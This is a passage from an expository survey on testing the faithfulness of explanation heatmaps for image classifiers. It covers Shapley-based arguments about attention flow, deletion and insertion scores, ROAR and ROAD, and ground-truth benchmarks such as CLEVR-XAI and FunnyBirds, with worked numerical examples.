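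Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also argue that no game has raw attention weights as its Shapley values. Shapley values must add up to the game's payoff (the efficiency property), so the payoff would have to be the total attention, with each token's value being the attention it receives. But a token's own attention weights add up to 1, so a token that attends to others adds 1 to the total when it joins, however much attention it receives. Input tokens don't attend to anything, so they add 0, even though other tokens attend to them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say the same reasoning rules out rollout.

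*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) objects that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity further on. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to a third, which can pass on only 0.5 in total. Either token alone can fill that capacity, so blocking one does affect how much the other can send. Because the two tokens are interchangeable, the symmetry property requires them to have equal values. Yet a single maximum-flow calculation may send all 0.5 through one and nothing through the other.

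Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) make the related objection in *Generalized Attention Flow* that a network can have many maximum flows. In the three-token example from the section on rollout, the maximum flow to the class token is 1. One maximum flow takes 0.25 from the class token's own input and 0.375 from each patch. Another takes 0.5 from the class token's input, 0.5 from p1 and nothing from p2.

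The first of these flows is the rollout result. Rollout's shares always form a maximum flow to the class token, because no connection carries more than its mixed attention weight and the shares add up to 1. A single calculation of the maximum flow could therefore return rollout's values or quite different ones.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht set up the same flow problem in two equivalent ways, reversing the connections in the second, and got different attributions for every sentence they tried. To fix this, they add a penalty that grows without limit as the flow along any connection approaches zero or its full capacity. This leaves a single best flow, which in Metzger and colleagues' example would be divided equally between the two tokens.

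The penalty makes the values unique, but the game is still additive, since the payoff for a set of tokens is the sum of their separate flows. Metzger and colleagues' own solution is also additive. They calculate a separate maximum flow for each token, define the payoff of a set as the sum of these flows, and acknowledge that this makes the Shapley property trivial. In the three-token example, the payoff for all the tokens together is 2, although a total flow of only 1 can reach the class token.

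Any list of numbers is the list of Shapley values for some additive game, in which a set's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers. This includes rollout scores, and raw attention weights if we measure them once in the complete network. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's result that attention weights are not Shapley values therefore holds only if attention is redistributed when tokens are absent. Their result that attention flows are Shapley values relies on not recalculating the flow when tokens are absent.

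The payoff also doesn't directly measure the class score. Like rollout, the flow is the same for every class. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the payoff doesn't measure whether a prediction is correct, but suggest that it reflects the model's confidence. This seems wrong for flow to the class token, because the total is 1 for every photograph.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also tried capacities based on gradients, which do depend on the class. They masked the highest-ranked words in film reviews and measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability, where a larger fall is better. The average fall was 0.313 with attention weights as capacities, 0.491 with gradients and 0.498 with the two multiplied together. For rollout, it was 0.354. All three flow methods have the same Shapley properties, so those properties can't explain the differences between their scores. These tests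 used only text, so they don't show how well the methods would work on images.

### Correct for the game, wrong for the pixels

A heatmap can have all four Shapley properties and still mark the wrong pixels, because its players are units inside the network. Suppose the filter in the four-cell network copies each pixel's brightness into the cell to its left. The two left cells then get their responses of 2 from the two right pixels. HiResCAM still gives the left cells 8 and −4, which are their exact Shapley values, so the heatmap marks the left side of the photograph. But if the pixels are the players and absent pixels are black, the right pixels have the values 8 and −4, and the left pixels, the only ones the heatmap marks, have 0 because they can't affect the score.

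A further problem with attention flow is that the payoff in its Shapley game is attention, not the classifier's output. As with rollout, a patch whose value vectors are all zero can still receive a large share, and that share can be its correct Shapley value in this game.

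## Testing heatmaps by removing pixels

Mathematical guarantees aren't enough, so researchers also test heatmaps on photographs. They usually remove the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and run the classifier again. If those pixels mattered, the class probability should fall quickly. Nobody has to judge the heatmap by eye, so how plausible it looks doesn't affect the result. But the result also depends on the removal method and on which changes in the output the tester counts.

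### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced two now widely used scores in *RISE* as an alternative to comparing heatmaps with boxes that people draw around objects. A classifier may recognise a car partly by the road, but a heatmap that correctly marks the road loses points when it is compared with a box around the car.

The deletion score takes three steps:

1. Run the classifier on the photograph and record the probability of the class.
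2. Black out the highest-ranked pixels, a fixed number at a time, and record the probability after each step until the whole image is black.
3. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve. A lower area is better.

Suppose a photograph has five equal patches, and two heatmaps rank them in opposite orders.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
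|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ranking | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| Reverse ranking | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.58 |

To get the area, we average each pair of neighbouring values, multiply by the step width of 1/5, and add the results. The first ranking's area is (0.7 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.1)/5 = 0.28. The first ranking is better because its top patches are the ones the classifier relies on.

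The insertion score starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. If both scores used the same fill, a ranking's insertion score would equal the deletion score of the reverse ranking, because the classifier would receive the same images in the opposite order. The first ranking would then have an insertion score of 0.58.

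Petsiuk and colleagues used different fills for deletion and insertion. For deletion, they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can infer the detail missing from a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred image, because restoring pixels onto a constant background creates sharp edges, and an oval region restored first may be classified as a balloon.

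Deletion and insertion can rank heatmaps differently even with the same fill. Suppose an image contains two views of a dog and a collar. Either view adds 0.5 to the probability, both views together also add 0.5, and the collar adds 0.4. A heatmap that ranks the left view first starts better on insertion, because showing only that view gives 0.5 and showing only the collar gives 0.4. A heatmap that ranks the collar first starts better on deletion, because removing the collar lowers the probability by 0.4, while removing the left view leaves it unchanged. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals are possible for two similar measures from language research. One measures the probability lost when only the marked words remain, and the other measures the probability lost when those words are removed.

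*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) observes that sharp heatmaps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion. It prefers deletion because the first steps stay close to the real photograph, whereas insertion in its experiments starts from a black image. Ayyar and colleagues compared methods on a vision transformer that classifies Mexican buildings. AttnLRP had a better deletion score than rollout (0.315 against 0.345) but a much worse insertion score (0.552 against 0.848).

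Some recent papers, including *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) and *Learn to Rank* (2026), also report the insertion score minus the deletion score. In the five-patch example, the difference is 0.30 for the first ranking and −0.30 for its reverse. A single number is convenient, but it doesn't show when a method does well on one score and badly on the other, as AttnLRP does.

### Checking the sizes of the values

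Deletion and insertion use only the order in which a heatmap ranks the pixels. Suppose removing three patches lowers the class score by 6, 3 and 1, regardless of which other patches are missing. A heatmap with the values 6, 3 and 1 is correct. One with the values 6, 5 and 1 exaggerates the second patch, but it gets the same deletion score because it ranks the patches the same way.

Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined, does take the sizes into account. We fix a number of pixels or regions, draw many random sets of that size, and replace each set with a baseline such as the average colour. For every set *S* we record two numbers:

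- the sum of the heatmap's values in *S*
- the fall in the classifier's output when *S* is replaced

The score is the Pearson correlation between the two lists. If we remove one patch at a time in the example, the correct heatmap gets 1 and the exaggerated one gets 0.90.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) set a stricter standard, sensitivity-*n*, in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A heatmap satisfies sensitivity-*n* if, for every set of *n* regions, their values add up to exactly the fall in output when those regions are removed. When *n* is the total number of regions, this is Shapley's efficiency property. They proved that the five methods they studied satisfy sensitivity-*n* for every *n* only if the classifier behaves like a linear model, because one number per region can't describe how regions interact.

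Exact Shapley values fail for the same reason. In the ear-or-tail classifier, the ear has a value of ½, but removing it alone changes nothing. Removing the ear and tail together lowers the output by 1, which matches the sum of their values. Removing the ear and background lowers it by 0, although their values add up to ½. The faithfulness correlation for sets of two is still 1, because the sums and the falls only need to lie on a straight line. Doubling every value, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the correlation, so it can be used for Grad-CAM and rollout, whose values aren't in units of the class score.

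Since exact equality is rare, Ancona and colleagues measured the correlation instead, using 100 random sets at each of many sizes. A method that removes one pixel at a time did best for small sets, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. Integrated gradients was better at capturing the joint effect of many pixels. A test with only one set size could therefore favour either method, depending on the size. For example, *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses 100 sets that each contain about 5% of an image's 150,528 numbers, so its faithfulness correlation is weak evidence about larger regions. Bhatt and colleagues also warn that a random sample of sets may give an inaccurate estimate.

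### ROAR: retraining on the altered photographs

A classifier that has never seen photographs with grey holes may fail on them whichever pixels are missing. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained a new ResNet-50 on photographs damaged in the same way, it reached 63.53%. Much of the original fall therefore happened because the images were unfamiliar, since most of the information needed to classify them was still there.

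Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to separate the two effects:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test photograph.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each photograph with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training photographs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test photographs. A lower accuracy means a better heatmap.

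They repeated the training five times for each setting, because networks trained on the same data can differ slightly.

Hooker and colleagues showed the benefit of retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They deliberately ranked the 12 useless features as the most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features in that order, so this worst possible ranking seemed to work. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 useless features were gone.

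On all three collections of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels, and usually did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the heatmaps of 15 noisy copies of a photograph, did far better than random.

Hooker and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM, rollout or Shapley attribution. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and included Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values. With DeepSHAP, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM was among the best methods. The paper suggests that smooth heatmaps may have an advantage, because smoothing another method's heatmaps made its results similar to Grad-CAM's.

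The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model. Hooker and colleagues accept this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, that is much weaker evidence that the pixels were uninformative to the original, because the new network may have learned to use something else. In the horse photographs with copyright marks, a heatmap that highlighted the mark was faithful to the older model. If we removed the marks and retrained, the new model could learn to recognise the horses instead. Its accuracy would then barely fall, and ROAR would rate the faithful heatmap as poor.

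ROAR thus measures how much information about the class disappears when the marked pixels are removed. This depends mostly on the photographs, and a network may not have used all of that information.

### ROAD: hiding the shape of the removed area

The position of the removed pixels can also reveal the class. Suppose one class has its object on the left and the other has it on the right. A good heatmap marks the object, so the removed area is on the left for one class and on the right for the other. A retrained network can use this difference to tell the classes apart. Its accuracy then stays high, so ROAR gives the heatmap a poor score even though it marked the right pixels.

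Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this leak on CIFAR-10 in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They trained a network on only the masks, black-and-white images that show which pixels a heatmap ranked highest. A network trained on one method's masks classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

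Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes it hard to tell which pixels were removed. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If some neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves a single system of equations for all the missing values. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to detect the averaging. When Rong and colleagues trained a network to spot the filled-in pixels, it made almost no mistakes when the fill was a constant colour and many more when ROAD supplied the fill.

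The paper compared eight methods, all variants of integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation, and examined how consistently different versions of the test ranked the methods.

| Rank correlation between two versions of the test | Constant colour | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first and lowest-ranked first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest-ranked first and lowest-ranked first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
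| With and without retraining, highest-ranked first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest-ranked first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With ROAD's fill, retraining changed the ranking of methods so little that Rong and colleagues left it out. Testing one method then took 33 seconds, compared with more than an hour for ROAR. The test also used the original classifier, which removes the main objection to retraining. The rankings with and without retraining may share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

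Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found one such bias. They blurred heatmaps without using the classifier or the photograph. Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD result in 78 of 81, even though it can't add information about the classifier and so shouldn't make a heatmap more faithful. A filter that spreads each local maximum over its neighbours did almost as well. Results for Grad-CAM were mixed, probably because its heatmaps are already smooth.

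Song and colleagues also removed random pixels and random rectangles from photographs of birds, without using a heatmap. With half of each photograph removed, a retrained network classified 71% of the photographs correctly when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a rectangle. A scattered pixel usually resembles one next to it, so removing it destroys little information, and ROAD's fill may even restore much of what was lost. Removing a rectangle can erase a whole head or wing.

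They proved that ROAR can favour a heatmap that contains no information about the model over one that does. Suppose an image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and its class is the colour of the first. An informative heatmap marks the pixel that a particular model relies on, which for some models is the second. A heatmap that always marks the first pixel gets a better ROAR result, because removing that pixel always destroys the information about the class. But this heatmap is the same for every model, so we can't learn anything about a particular model from it.

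### A coefficient for vision transformers

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, object that deletion removes low-ranked pixels only after all the high-ranked ones are gone. For one photograph of a linnet, the classifier's confidence collapsed after the first 30% of the pixels were removed, even when the heatmap was random, so the order of the remaining 70% hardly affected the score.

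Their coefficient, SaCo, sorts the pixels by heatmap value, divides them into ten equal groups, and replaces each group separately with the photograph's average colour. It then compares every pair of groups. If the group with the higher heatmap values causes at least as large a fall in the class probability as the other group, SaCo adds the difference between their total heatmap values to a running score. Otherwise, it subtracts that difference. Dividing the final score by the sum of all the differences gives a number between −1 and 1.

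Suppose three groups have total values of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. Removing the first group lowers the probability more than removing either of the others, as expected, so its differences in total value from them, 3 and 5, are added. Removing the second group should lower the probability more than removing the third but doesn't, so their difference of 2 is subtracted. The coefficient is (3 + 5 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Deletion would treat a heatmap with totals of 6, 3 and 2.9 in the same way, but in the coefficient's sum the mistake would subtract only 0.1 instead of 2.

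Wu and colleagues applied the coefficient to three vision transformers on ImageNet.

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Attention rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| GAE (attention weighted by gradients) | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |

Rollout did better than raw attention, and Grad-CAM did worse than both. Adding gradients helped more than combining layers. With ten groups, weighting the last layer's attention by its gradients raised the coefficient from 0.184 to 0.378. The Grad-CAM result covers only one of many possible ways to adapt the method to vision transformers, so another choice of layer might score differently. Wu and colleagues didn't test Shapley values.

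The coefficient correlated less with four older measures based on gradual removal (rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.22) than those measures did with each other (0.48 on average). Random heatmaps scored close to zero on the coefficient, but on the older measures they sometimes scored better than heatmaps from established methods. Integrated gradients came first on the three older measures that remove the highest-ranked pixels first, and last on the one that removes the lowest-ranked pixels first.

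These results show that the coefficient measures something different, but they don't establish that it measures faithfulness better. It still fills in removed pixels with a flat colour and doesn't retrain the classifier, so unnatural images can affect it. It also handles redundancy badly. If the two views of a dog are in separate groups, removing any single group leaves the output unchanged. Every comparison is then a tie, which the formula counts as a success, so any heatmap that keeps the views in separate groups would get a perfect 1.

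### When a heatmap and its test use the same removals

A removal test largely repeats what Shapley attribution does to compute its values. KernelSHAP fits sums of its values to the classifier's outputs for masked images, and faithfulness correlation measures how closely such sums follow the changes in those outputs. If both fill masked pixels the same way, the test largely measures how good KernelSHAP's fit is. Grad-CAM and rollout don't use masked images, so they don't have this advantage.

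In the whale example, the black region A got a Shapley value of zero with a black fill, although the classifier used only A. A test that also blacks out regions misses this error, and the heatmap even satisfies sensitivity-*n* for every *n*. A test that fills A with content from random photographs would reveal the error, because the average output would fall from 1 to ½.

The advantage is smaller for deletion and insertion because they follow a single order of removal, whereas Shapley values average over all orders. The regions with the highest Shapley values may not form the best group, as in the example of the network that adds up handwritten digits. So even exact Shapley values don't guarantee the best insertion score with the same fill.

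RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' own heatmap method, raises the same concern because it darkens pixels and their deletion test blacks them out. It darkens random parts of a photograph thousands of times, then gives each pixel the average class probability over the versions in which that pixel stays visible. For ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion, where lower is better, compared with 0.123 for Grad-CAM. Its lead was larger on insertion, where higher is better (0.727 against 0.677). That test used blur instead of black, so the shared fill probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

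Newer methods optimise the heatmap for this kind of test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* directly optimises the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) run 2,000 optimisation steps on each photograph to search for a small area that preserves the classifier's output when distorted and blurred content replaces the rest. They report competitive insertion and deletion scores.

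High scores are useful evidence if the aim is to find pixels that are enough for the classifier's answer. But *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which also optimises the insertion curve, points out that neither score constrains the network's internal computation. The network might reach the same probability from the selected pixels through a different computation from the one it used on the whole photograph.

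Testing a Shapley heatmap with its own removal method is a sensible way to measure estimation error. But we can't use it to judge whether the removal method was a good choice, or whether Shapley attribution is more faithful than Grad-CAM.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

Shanklin and colleagues divide a faithfulness test into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result in each comparison, and how to combine the results. They argue that the purpose of the explanation should justify these choices, because "faithfulness" alone doesn't determine them. Someone looking for evidence that is enough for a classification has reason to use insertion, while someone who wants to know how much the output depends on a suspicious detail should remove that detail. Anyone comparing heatmap methods should make these choices before computing any scores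 and apply the same ones to every method.

The fill that replaces removed pixels is the most important setting to control. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites earlier work in which the ranking of six methods changed with the fill. *Learn to Rank* averages its results over black, the mean colour and blur. Averaging makes the results less dependent on one arbitrary choice, but separate results would show whether a method performs best with every fill or only with the one used to compute its heatmaps. At least one fill in the test should differ from those used to compute any of the heatmaps.

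A heatmap's resolution also affects its score. Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 starts from a 7 × 7 grid, so its highest-ranked pixels form compact areas, while a pixel-level method may scatter them across the image. Song and colleagues' rectangles show how much that difference alone can affect a score. We can average every heatmap over the same grid of patches before ranking the patches. This discards the detail in finer heatmaps, so it suits questions about regions better than questions about thin outlines.

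The test also needs a rule for ordering pixels with tied values. Grad-CAM sets all negative values to zero, which can leave a large part of the image with the same rank. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* breaks ties row by row, so the removal order of tied pixels depends on their position in the image, not on the heatmap. Repeating the test several times with random tie-breaking would show how much this affects the score.

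Simple controls help to interpret the scores. Hooker and colleagues included random rankings and an edge detector, neither of which uses the classifier. Song and colleagues' results suggest that random blocks and a blurred copy of each heatmap would also be useful controls. If blurring improves the score as much as switching to a new method does, the new method's advantage may come from smoothness.

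Average scores should be reported with how much they vary between photographs. In Ayyar and colleagues' test on Mexican buildings, the mean deletion score was 0.345 for rollout (standard deviation 0.179) and 0.414 for Grad-CAM (standard deviation 0.173). Much of that variation may come from the photographs themselves, since the classification of some is harder to disrupt whichever pixels are removed. Both methods explained the same photographs, so comparing their scores on each photograph would show more clearly how consistently rollout did better.

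## Testing heatmaps against known answers

A removal test alters the photograph, and the alteration can affect the classifier. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the image as it is and comparing the heatmap with a known answer. How much the comparison proves depends on where that answer comes from. A hand-drawn outline of a cow shows where the cow is, but the classifier may have used the grass. In an artificial image, the designer decides which parts carry information about the class. If the designer also cuts every connection between part of the image and the class score, any heat there must be wrong.

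### Hand-drawn outlines

Many photo collections include boxes or outlines that people drew around the objects. A localisation score measures how far a heatmap falls on the annotated object. Three scores are common:

- The pointing game is the share of photographs in which the brightest pixel lies inside the object.
- Overlap, or intersection over union, keeps only the pixels above a threshold. It divides the area that these pixels share with the object by the total area that the two cover together.
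- The share of heat inside the outline is the sum of the heatmap's values inside the object, divided by the sum over the whole image.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) adds a score based on ranks. If the object has 500 pixels, the score is the share of the heatmap's 500 brightest pixels that lie inside the object.

These scores can disagree. Suppose an image has eight equal cells and the object fills four of them. Heatmap A has the values 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 on the object and 0.2 in each of the other cells. Heatmap B has 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 on the object and 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0 elsewhere.

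| Score | Heatmap A | Heatmap B |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Hit | Hit |
| Overlap, threshold 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Overlap, threshold 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Share of heat inside | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Share of the four brightest cells inside | 1 | 0.75 |

With a threshold of 0.3, heatmap A matches the object perfectly. With 0.7, only one of its cells remains and heatmap B is better.

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, found the same kind of reversal on 500 photographs of skin lesions. Aksoy trained ResNet-18 to recognise melanoma and compared heatmaps from seven methods with outlines of the lesions. The table lists the four best methods at a threshold of 0.3. XRAI is a version of integrated gradients that ranks whole regions.

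| Method | Overlap at 0.3 | Overlap at 0.5 | Overlap at 0.7 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |

LIME rose from fourth place to first as the threshold increased, while Grad-CAM came third at all three thresholds. LIME's heatmaps marked each region as either on or off, so the threshold had no effect on them, while the other methods' heatmaps lost more and more pixels. A method's score at one threshold can differ by more than 200 percentage points from its score over all thresholds. Aksoy describes this as a change in rankings, but it is a change in score.

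To avoid having to pick a single threshold, Aksoy measures the overlap at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the curve. The score still depends on how a method scales its values. For example, squaring every value in a heatmap keeps the pixels in the same order, but fewer of them pass each threshold.

Rashid and colleagues avoid this in their tests of Shapley heatmaps by keeping the top 1% of pixels, then the top 2%, and so on, so that only the order matters. But the average overlap then depends on the size of the object. If the object covers a share *g* of the image, even a perfect heatmap scores only

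*g*/2 + *g* × ln(1/*g*)

This is about 0.28 for an object that covers a tenth of the image and 0.60 for one that covers half. Such averages can be compared only between methods applied to the same photographs.

Grad-CAM's results depend on object size. In Aksoy's test, its area under the curve was 0.046 for small lesions and 0.171 for large ones, the steepest rise of the seven methods. Aksoy took the heatmap from the second-to-last group of layers, where Grad-CAM is often less accurate, so the usual layer might have given different results.

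A heatmap can also get a good localisation score without locating anything. Any box at least half as wide and half as high as the photograph contains the photograph's centre, wherever the box lies. Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle. Arras and colleagues cite earlier work in which always pointing to the centre did well in the pointing game. A method whose heatmaps are bright in the middle by default therefore gets credit for objects it didn't find. Reporting the score of a fixed central spot alongside each method's score would show how much of that score a central bias could explain.

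Conversely, a faithful heatmap can score badly. Arras and colleagues mention classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, or that find a "herd of sheep" in an empty green landscape. A faithful heatmap for the sheep would mark the landscape and fail the pointing game, as would a faithful heatmap for the older model on the horse photographs. A faithful heatmap also scores low on overlap when the classifier uses only the animal's head, because the outline includes the body.

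According to Rashid and colleagues, an outline is the right answer if the outlined region alone produces the same output as the whole photograph. We can test this for each photograph, but only by removing everything outside the outline, which raises all the problems of choosing what to replace it with.

### Questions about a single object

Arras and colleagues avoided background cues by using computer-drawn scenes. Each scene has 3 to 10 simple shapes at random places on a plain grey surface. A network receives the scene and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and chooses one of 28 answers. Only one object matters for such a question, so most of the heat should fall on it. The test, called CLEVR-XAI, has 10,000 scenes and 39,761 of these questions. The network answered 98.2% of the questions correctly.

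Grad-CAM had the lowest score of all the methods. On average, 9% of its heat was on the right object and 68% was on the empty surface. Layer-wise relevance propagation put 85% on the right object, and integrated gradients put 71% there. Arras and colleagues chose the best settings for each method using the same questions, so poorly chosen settings don't explain Grad-CAM's low score.

Grad-CAM's coarse grid partly explains its 9% share, which rose to 29% when the object was large. Arras and colleagues also blame the averaging of gradients. Their network combines every pair of locations in the last feature maps before producing an answer, so the gradients that Grad-CAM averages can vary between locations. The gradient can't vary this way at the last layer of an ordinary ResNet, so the 9% is probably weak evidence of how Grad-CAM performs there.

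The tests didn't include attention rollout or any Shapley method, but one result is a warning for GradientSHAP, which, like integrated gradients, averages gradients between a baseline and the image. Integrated gradients put only 27% of its heat on the right object when the baseline was black, compared with 71% when it was the average colour.

The test assumes that the network's answer depends on the region the designers chose. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which nobody can answer without using the object itself. The scores hardly changed, and Grad-CAM's was again 9%. Still, the outlines leave out shadows, which could help the network recognise a shape. The network may also need information from the other objects to identify the tiny cyan sphere, so heat on those objects isn't necessarily wrong, though heat on the bare surface is harder to justify.

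### Birds with removable parts

With artificial images, researchers can also remove a part cleanly and measure what the network does without it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, designed 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. To remove the beak, they drew the same scene again without it, which left no black patch. They also removed random parts from half of the training images so that the networks' training would include incomplete birds.

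Hesse and colleagues define a part's true importance as the fall in the class score when that part is removed. They compare heatmaps with this importance in several ways, and the table gives three of them. Completeness combines several checks, including whether the marked parts are enough for the network's answer and whether unimportant parts stay unmarked. The rank correlation compares the order of the five parts by heat with their order by true importance. Hesse and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and the table converts it back. The class test uses heatmaps for two other species, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird in the image, and checks whether each heatmap favours the right pair. Guessing would score 0.5 on this test.

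| Method | Network | Completeness | Rank correlation | Class test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Attention rollout | ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.52 | Not possible |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | ViT-B/16 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.95 |

The class test doesn't work for rollout, which gives every class the same heatmap. Grad-CAM produced different heatmaps for different classes in the vision transformer, but they favoured the right parts no more often than guessing. Rollout ranked the parts by importance at least as well as the method that adds gradients, but the difference is too small to mean much, because retraining the transformer changed these ranking correlations by a similar amount for other methods.

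Grad-CAM did much better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, although averaging the gradients can cause errors only in VGG-16. ResNet-50's coarser grid may be one reason, since Hesse and colleagues point out that the parts are fairly small. But integrated gradients and RISE, which don't use that grid, also ranked the parts less accurately on ResNet-50. ResNet-50 itself is probably harder to explain with one number per part.

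Hesse and colleagues also checked whether the networks ignored the background, which few tests on photographs do. They removed the background objects one at a time, and for the three networks in the table the class score fell by less than 5% in at least 99% of cases.

If a beak and a tail are each enough to identify a species, a test that removes one part at a time may treat both as unimportant. A heatmap that gives them equal Shapley values would then lose points. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this score assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately. Their completeness checks are more tolerant because one accepts any set of parts that is enough to identify the species.

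The earlier tests did not include a Shapley method. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) tested KernelSHAP on black-and-white silhouettes of the same birds in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. Some species look identical without colour, so they kept 47 of the 50. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell these apart and again used the fall in its output as the true importance of each part.

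KernelSHAP scored 0.85 at separating important pixels from randomly chosen ones, where chance gives 0.5. LIME scored 0.93, and the three gradient methods scored between 0.50 and 0.56. But KernelSHAP was poor at dividing importance correctly among the parts. It scored 0.34 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical heatmaps, and no method exceeded 0.38. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that KernelSHAP and LIME highlight the bird but not the right parts of it.

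This is weak evidence against Shapley values themselves. KernelSHAP ran the network on only 25 masked versions of each image, and 500 were too few for stable heatmaps in an earlier test on photographs. The regions came from an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position, and a white silhouette has no colour edge between wing and body. The removal method is also cruder than in the original birds, because it turns a part's pixels black. If the wing lies in front of the body, this leaves a wing-shaped hole whose outline the network can still detect.

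### Photographs with no connection to the score

Changing the network instead of the image gives the firmest answers. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) introduced the grids of four photographs in which Grad-CAM highlighted a photograph that couldn't affect the score. Rao and colleagues developed these grids because an ordinary grid, in which one network processes all four photographs together, gives no certain answer. In one ordinary grid, the score for a dog at the top left also depended on a dog of another breed at the bottom right, so heat on the second dog looked like an error but was partly correct.

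Sending each photograph through the network separately rules this out. It is also stricter than blacking out three of the photographs. Rao and colleagues point out that a black patch can still affect the output through its shape and position, which is impossible through a connection with a weight of zero.

The localisation score is the share of positive heat that falls on the right photograph, so evenly spread heat scores 0.25. On ordinary grids with four different classes, Grad-CAM did well at the last convolutional layer. It did worse on the disconnected grids, where methods that multiply each input by its own gradient were nearly perfect. RISE did poorly because it masks random areas in several photographs at once, so a disconnected photograph can share the credit for a connected one.

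Rao and colleagues tested neither rollout nor a Shapley method. Exact Shapley values would certainly be zero for pixels that never change the output. Permutation sampling would also give them zero, because every change it averages is zero. KernelSHAP might not, if it fits its additive model to a small sample of masked images.

They also found that blurring helps on ordinary grids. Integrated gradients, computed for the pixels of VGG-11, located the right photograph poorly, but after a strong blur it did better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The blur uses no information about the network, so a smooth heatmap can score better just because it is smooth, as in the removal tests. On disconnected grids, blurring lowered the score slightly because it spread heat across the borders.

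These grids and the network that couldn't use the bottom of the image can both prove that a heatmap is wrong. A heatmap that passes these tests may still be wrong, because nobody knows which pixels inside the connected photograph mattered.

### Informative or merely visible

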